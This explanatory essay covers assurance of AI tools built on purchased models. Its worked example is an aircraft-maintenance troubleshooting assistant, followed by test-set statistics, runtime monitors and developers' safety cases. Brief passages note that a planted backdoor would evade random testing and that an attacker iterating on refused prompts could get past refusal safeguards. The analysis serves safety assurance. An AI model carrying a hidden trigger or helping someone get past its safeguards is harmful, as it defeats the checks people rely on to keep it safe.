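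In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes that the behaviour of learned systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". The paper also gives a rule for AI tools used by airlines, maintenance companies and other approved organisations. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is the formal process of showing that a tool can be trusted. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. An airline could apply this rule without knowing how a model was trained.

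The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for a stated intended use. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices built on generative models in November 2024. The manufacturer of such a device may use another company's model without knowing what data it was trained on, but can still test the finished device on patients like those it is meant for.

### A specification made of test data

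These approaches move the specification out of the training data. Even if nobody can state what those data should contain, engineers can still state what the product is for, restrict it to that use, and collect verification data that represent the use. People can then check the product against the test set, as they would against a low-level requirement. Unlike a low-level requirement, the test set doesn't tell anyone how to build the product, but the company doesn't need that because it bought the model ready-made.

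At an EASA event, Lufthansa Group described its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. In an invented example of such a tool, a mechanic enters a fault report, and the assistant finds the matching task in the aircraft's approved maintenance manual.

| Element | Troubleshooting assistant |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A mechanic follows the wrong task, and the aircraft flies with the fault unrepaired |
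| Intended use | Name the task that matches the report, or answer "no match" |
| Operational design domain | One aircraft type, 30 aircraft systems, reports in English by the airline's own staff, current edition of the manual |
| Safety requirement | Name a wrong task for fewer than one report in 1,000 |
| Usefulness requirement | Name the right task for at least 80% of reports |
| Test set | 3,000 past reports chosen at random, with the right task agreed by two licensed engineers |
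| Pass rule | No wrong task in the 3,000 reports |

The usefulness requirement is necessary because an assistant that always answered "no match" would pass the safety test. Each row follows from an earlier one, so an engineer can trace a test report back to the hazard. The test set is also small enough that one person could inspect it in about six weeks, at five minutes a report.

The pass rule is based on the chance that an assistant with true error rate p makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, which is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% for p = 1/1,000 and lower for any higher rate. If the assistant makes no mistakes, the airline can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure support an upper limit of 3/n on the error rate. If the airline wanted to tolerate one mistake, it would need roughly 4,750 tests to support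 the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the reports are independent and come from the same distribution as the reports in service. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the airline might run 300 reports ten times each. This would help find unstable answers, but it samples only 300 reports, so a clean result would support a limit of about 1%. If the airline tested the assistant alongside its mechanics, without letting them see the answers, it could collect 3,000 new reports in a few days, but reports from a few days in July would include no faults caused by ice.

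Errors in the labels matter more as the required failure rate gets lower. If the engineers agreed on the wrong task for one report in 200, about 15 labels in the test set would be wrong, and a perfect assistant would appear to fail about 15 times. The airline could recheck those reports and correct the labels. It would probably not recheck reports on which the assistant and the engineers had made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are plausible because the model learned from text by people with similar habits.

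Repeated testing also weakens the result. Suppose the assistant's true error rate is exactly one in 1,000, and the airline changes the model's instructions after each failed test, but the error rate doesn't change. Even with 3,000 fresh reports each time, the assistant has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The airline should make its adjustments on other data and use the test set once.

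### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose one report in 10,000 concerns a particular crack in the landing gear. A random test set of 3,000 reports has a 74% chance of containing none of these. The assistant could name the wrong task for this crack every time and still satisfy the requirement. If the mechanics file 1,000 reports a day, it would make this mistake about once every ten days.

The airline can write a separate requirement for the landing-gear crack if its hazard analysis identifies the crack. But 3,000 real reports of it would take more than 80 years to accumulate. Engineers would have to write most of the examples themselves, and the claim would then depend on how well those examples imitate real reports. The evidence is limited even for whole aircraft systems. If the 3,000 reports were spread evenly over 30 systems, each system would have 100, and a clean result for one system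 would support a limit no lower than 3%.

The statistical limit applies to random draws from ordinary reports, not to inputs chosen to cause a failure. A backdoor like those Souly and colleagues planted would probably never activate during the test, because ordinary reports don't contain its trigger.

The supplier may also change the model after the airline has tested it. Shaw writes that the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file on 19 July 2024, causing outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. The company initially explained, in essence, that it had validated its code in February and had since released only data. A new version of a language model is also a file of data, and its supplier may install it without changing the airline's software. The airline needs either a contract that keeps the tested version available or enough fresh reports to repeat the test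 on each new one.

The AI Act similarly treats a change to a covered system after sale as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A provider that expects its supplier to update the model would benefit from including a retesting plan in that assessment.

A test set of fault reports, however large, also contains no evidence about abilities that nobody asked for. The model behind the assistant can write fraudulent emails, give medical advice and invent a reason to skip an inspection. The Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, such as a mechanic asking the assistant whether an inspection can wait until tomorrow. But it would be hard to foresee everything that a general-purpose model could do in a workshop.

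### Restricting the output instead of the data

The airline can deal with many of the extra abilities by limiting what reaches the mechanic. If software accepts only a task number from the manual or "no match", the mechanic will never see a fraudulent email, even if the model can write one. The software can also check that the task exists in the current edition and that the manual lists it for the reported fault code. These checks catch invented tasks and many wrong ones, and they don't depend on what the model learned.

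In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers of cars, drones and robots should stop trying to make the model itself the trusted part of the system. The model would instead propose descriptions and plans in an explicit form, and other components would check them wherever people can state formally what counts as correct.

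They also want a written contract at the point where a learned component passes information to the rest of the system. For example, a component that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, its uncertainty, how long the report remains valid, and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown". At runtime, they rely on the established Simplex architecture, in which a capable learned controller normally runs the system, a monitor watches for danger, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects it.

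Monitoring works best for properties that engineers can define. A monitor can check whether a car keeps a given distance from every detected object. It is much less able to identify a pedestrian that the perception system missed because, as Salay and colleagues argued, nobody can write a full definition of a pedestrian to check against. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into the explicit description of the scene, and recommend treating that description as uncertain.

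Restrictions also remove some of the flexibility that made the general-purpose model attractive. Mechanics would probably like to ask follow-up questions and get explanations in full sentences. Once the airline allows that, the simple check on task numbers covers only part of the output, and the 3,000 tests cover only some of the uses. The airline would need new requirements, such as that an explanation shall not contradict the manual, and a way to judge whether an explanation meets them. Shaw warns that successful products tend to acquire new responsibilities, and that people should require more confidence in them as failures become more serious and people become less likely to notice a problem in time.

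The remaining risk depends on the rest of the procedure. At 1,000 reports a day, the safety requirement would allow almost one wrong task a day. That may be acceptable if the software check stops most of them and the mechanic confirms the fault before starting work, but it would not be if the mechanic simply followed the assistant. EASA notes that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

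For the most critical functions, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340 years on 1,000 test rigs running day and night. Nobody can test for that long, so assurance for conventional avionics relies on requirements, reviews and traceability. General-purpose models come with little evidence of those kinds, which is a good reason for EASA to limit off-the-shelf models to less critical functions.

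### The developer's own safety argument

The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder case to make than the airline, because the model has no single use to sample from. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore focus their safety arguments mainly on severe harms. They test whether a model could give substantial help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If the tests suggest it could not, they argue that it lacks the ability. If they suggest it could, the developers argue that safeguards such as refusals and monitoring will prevent misuse. Most of the evidence for both arguments comes from the model's behavior in tests.

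For the airline, a test report is an example of the actual use, but the developer's biology questions stand in for the much larger and vaguer ability to help someone make a weapon. A poor score may mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. The score can also understate what the model could do for a user with a search engine, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well once the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

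Misuse also undermines the statistical argument. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in 10,000 requests on average. Testers who wrote 3,000 harmful requests would still see the model refuse all of them 74% of the time. An attacker who automated 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 63% figure assumes that the attacker's requests are no better than the testers', but a real attacker would learn from refusals and keep the phrasings that came closest to working.

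The developer has evidence that its customers can't get. With the weights, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject and measure how quickly the ability appears. With the corpus, it can show that it filtered the subject out. Together these make a low test score easier to believe. A weak prompt could cause a low score, but it has no effect on which documents are in the corpus, and if the filter missed some, the scores after fine-tuning would tend to show it. When the corpus and the weights are private, outsiders have to trust the developer on this part of the argument unless it gives an independent evaluator access to both.
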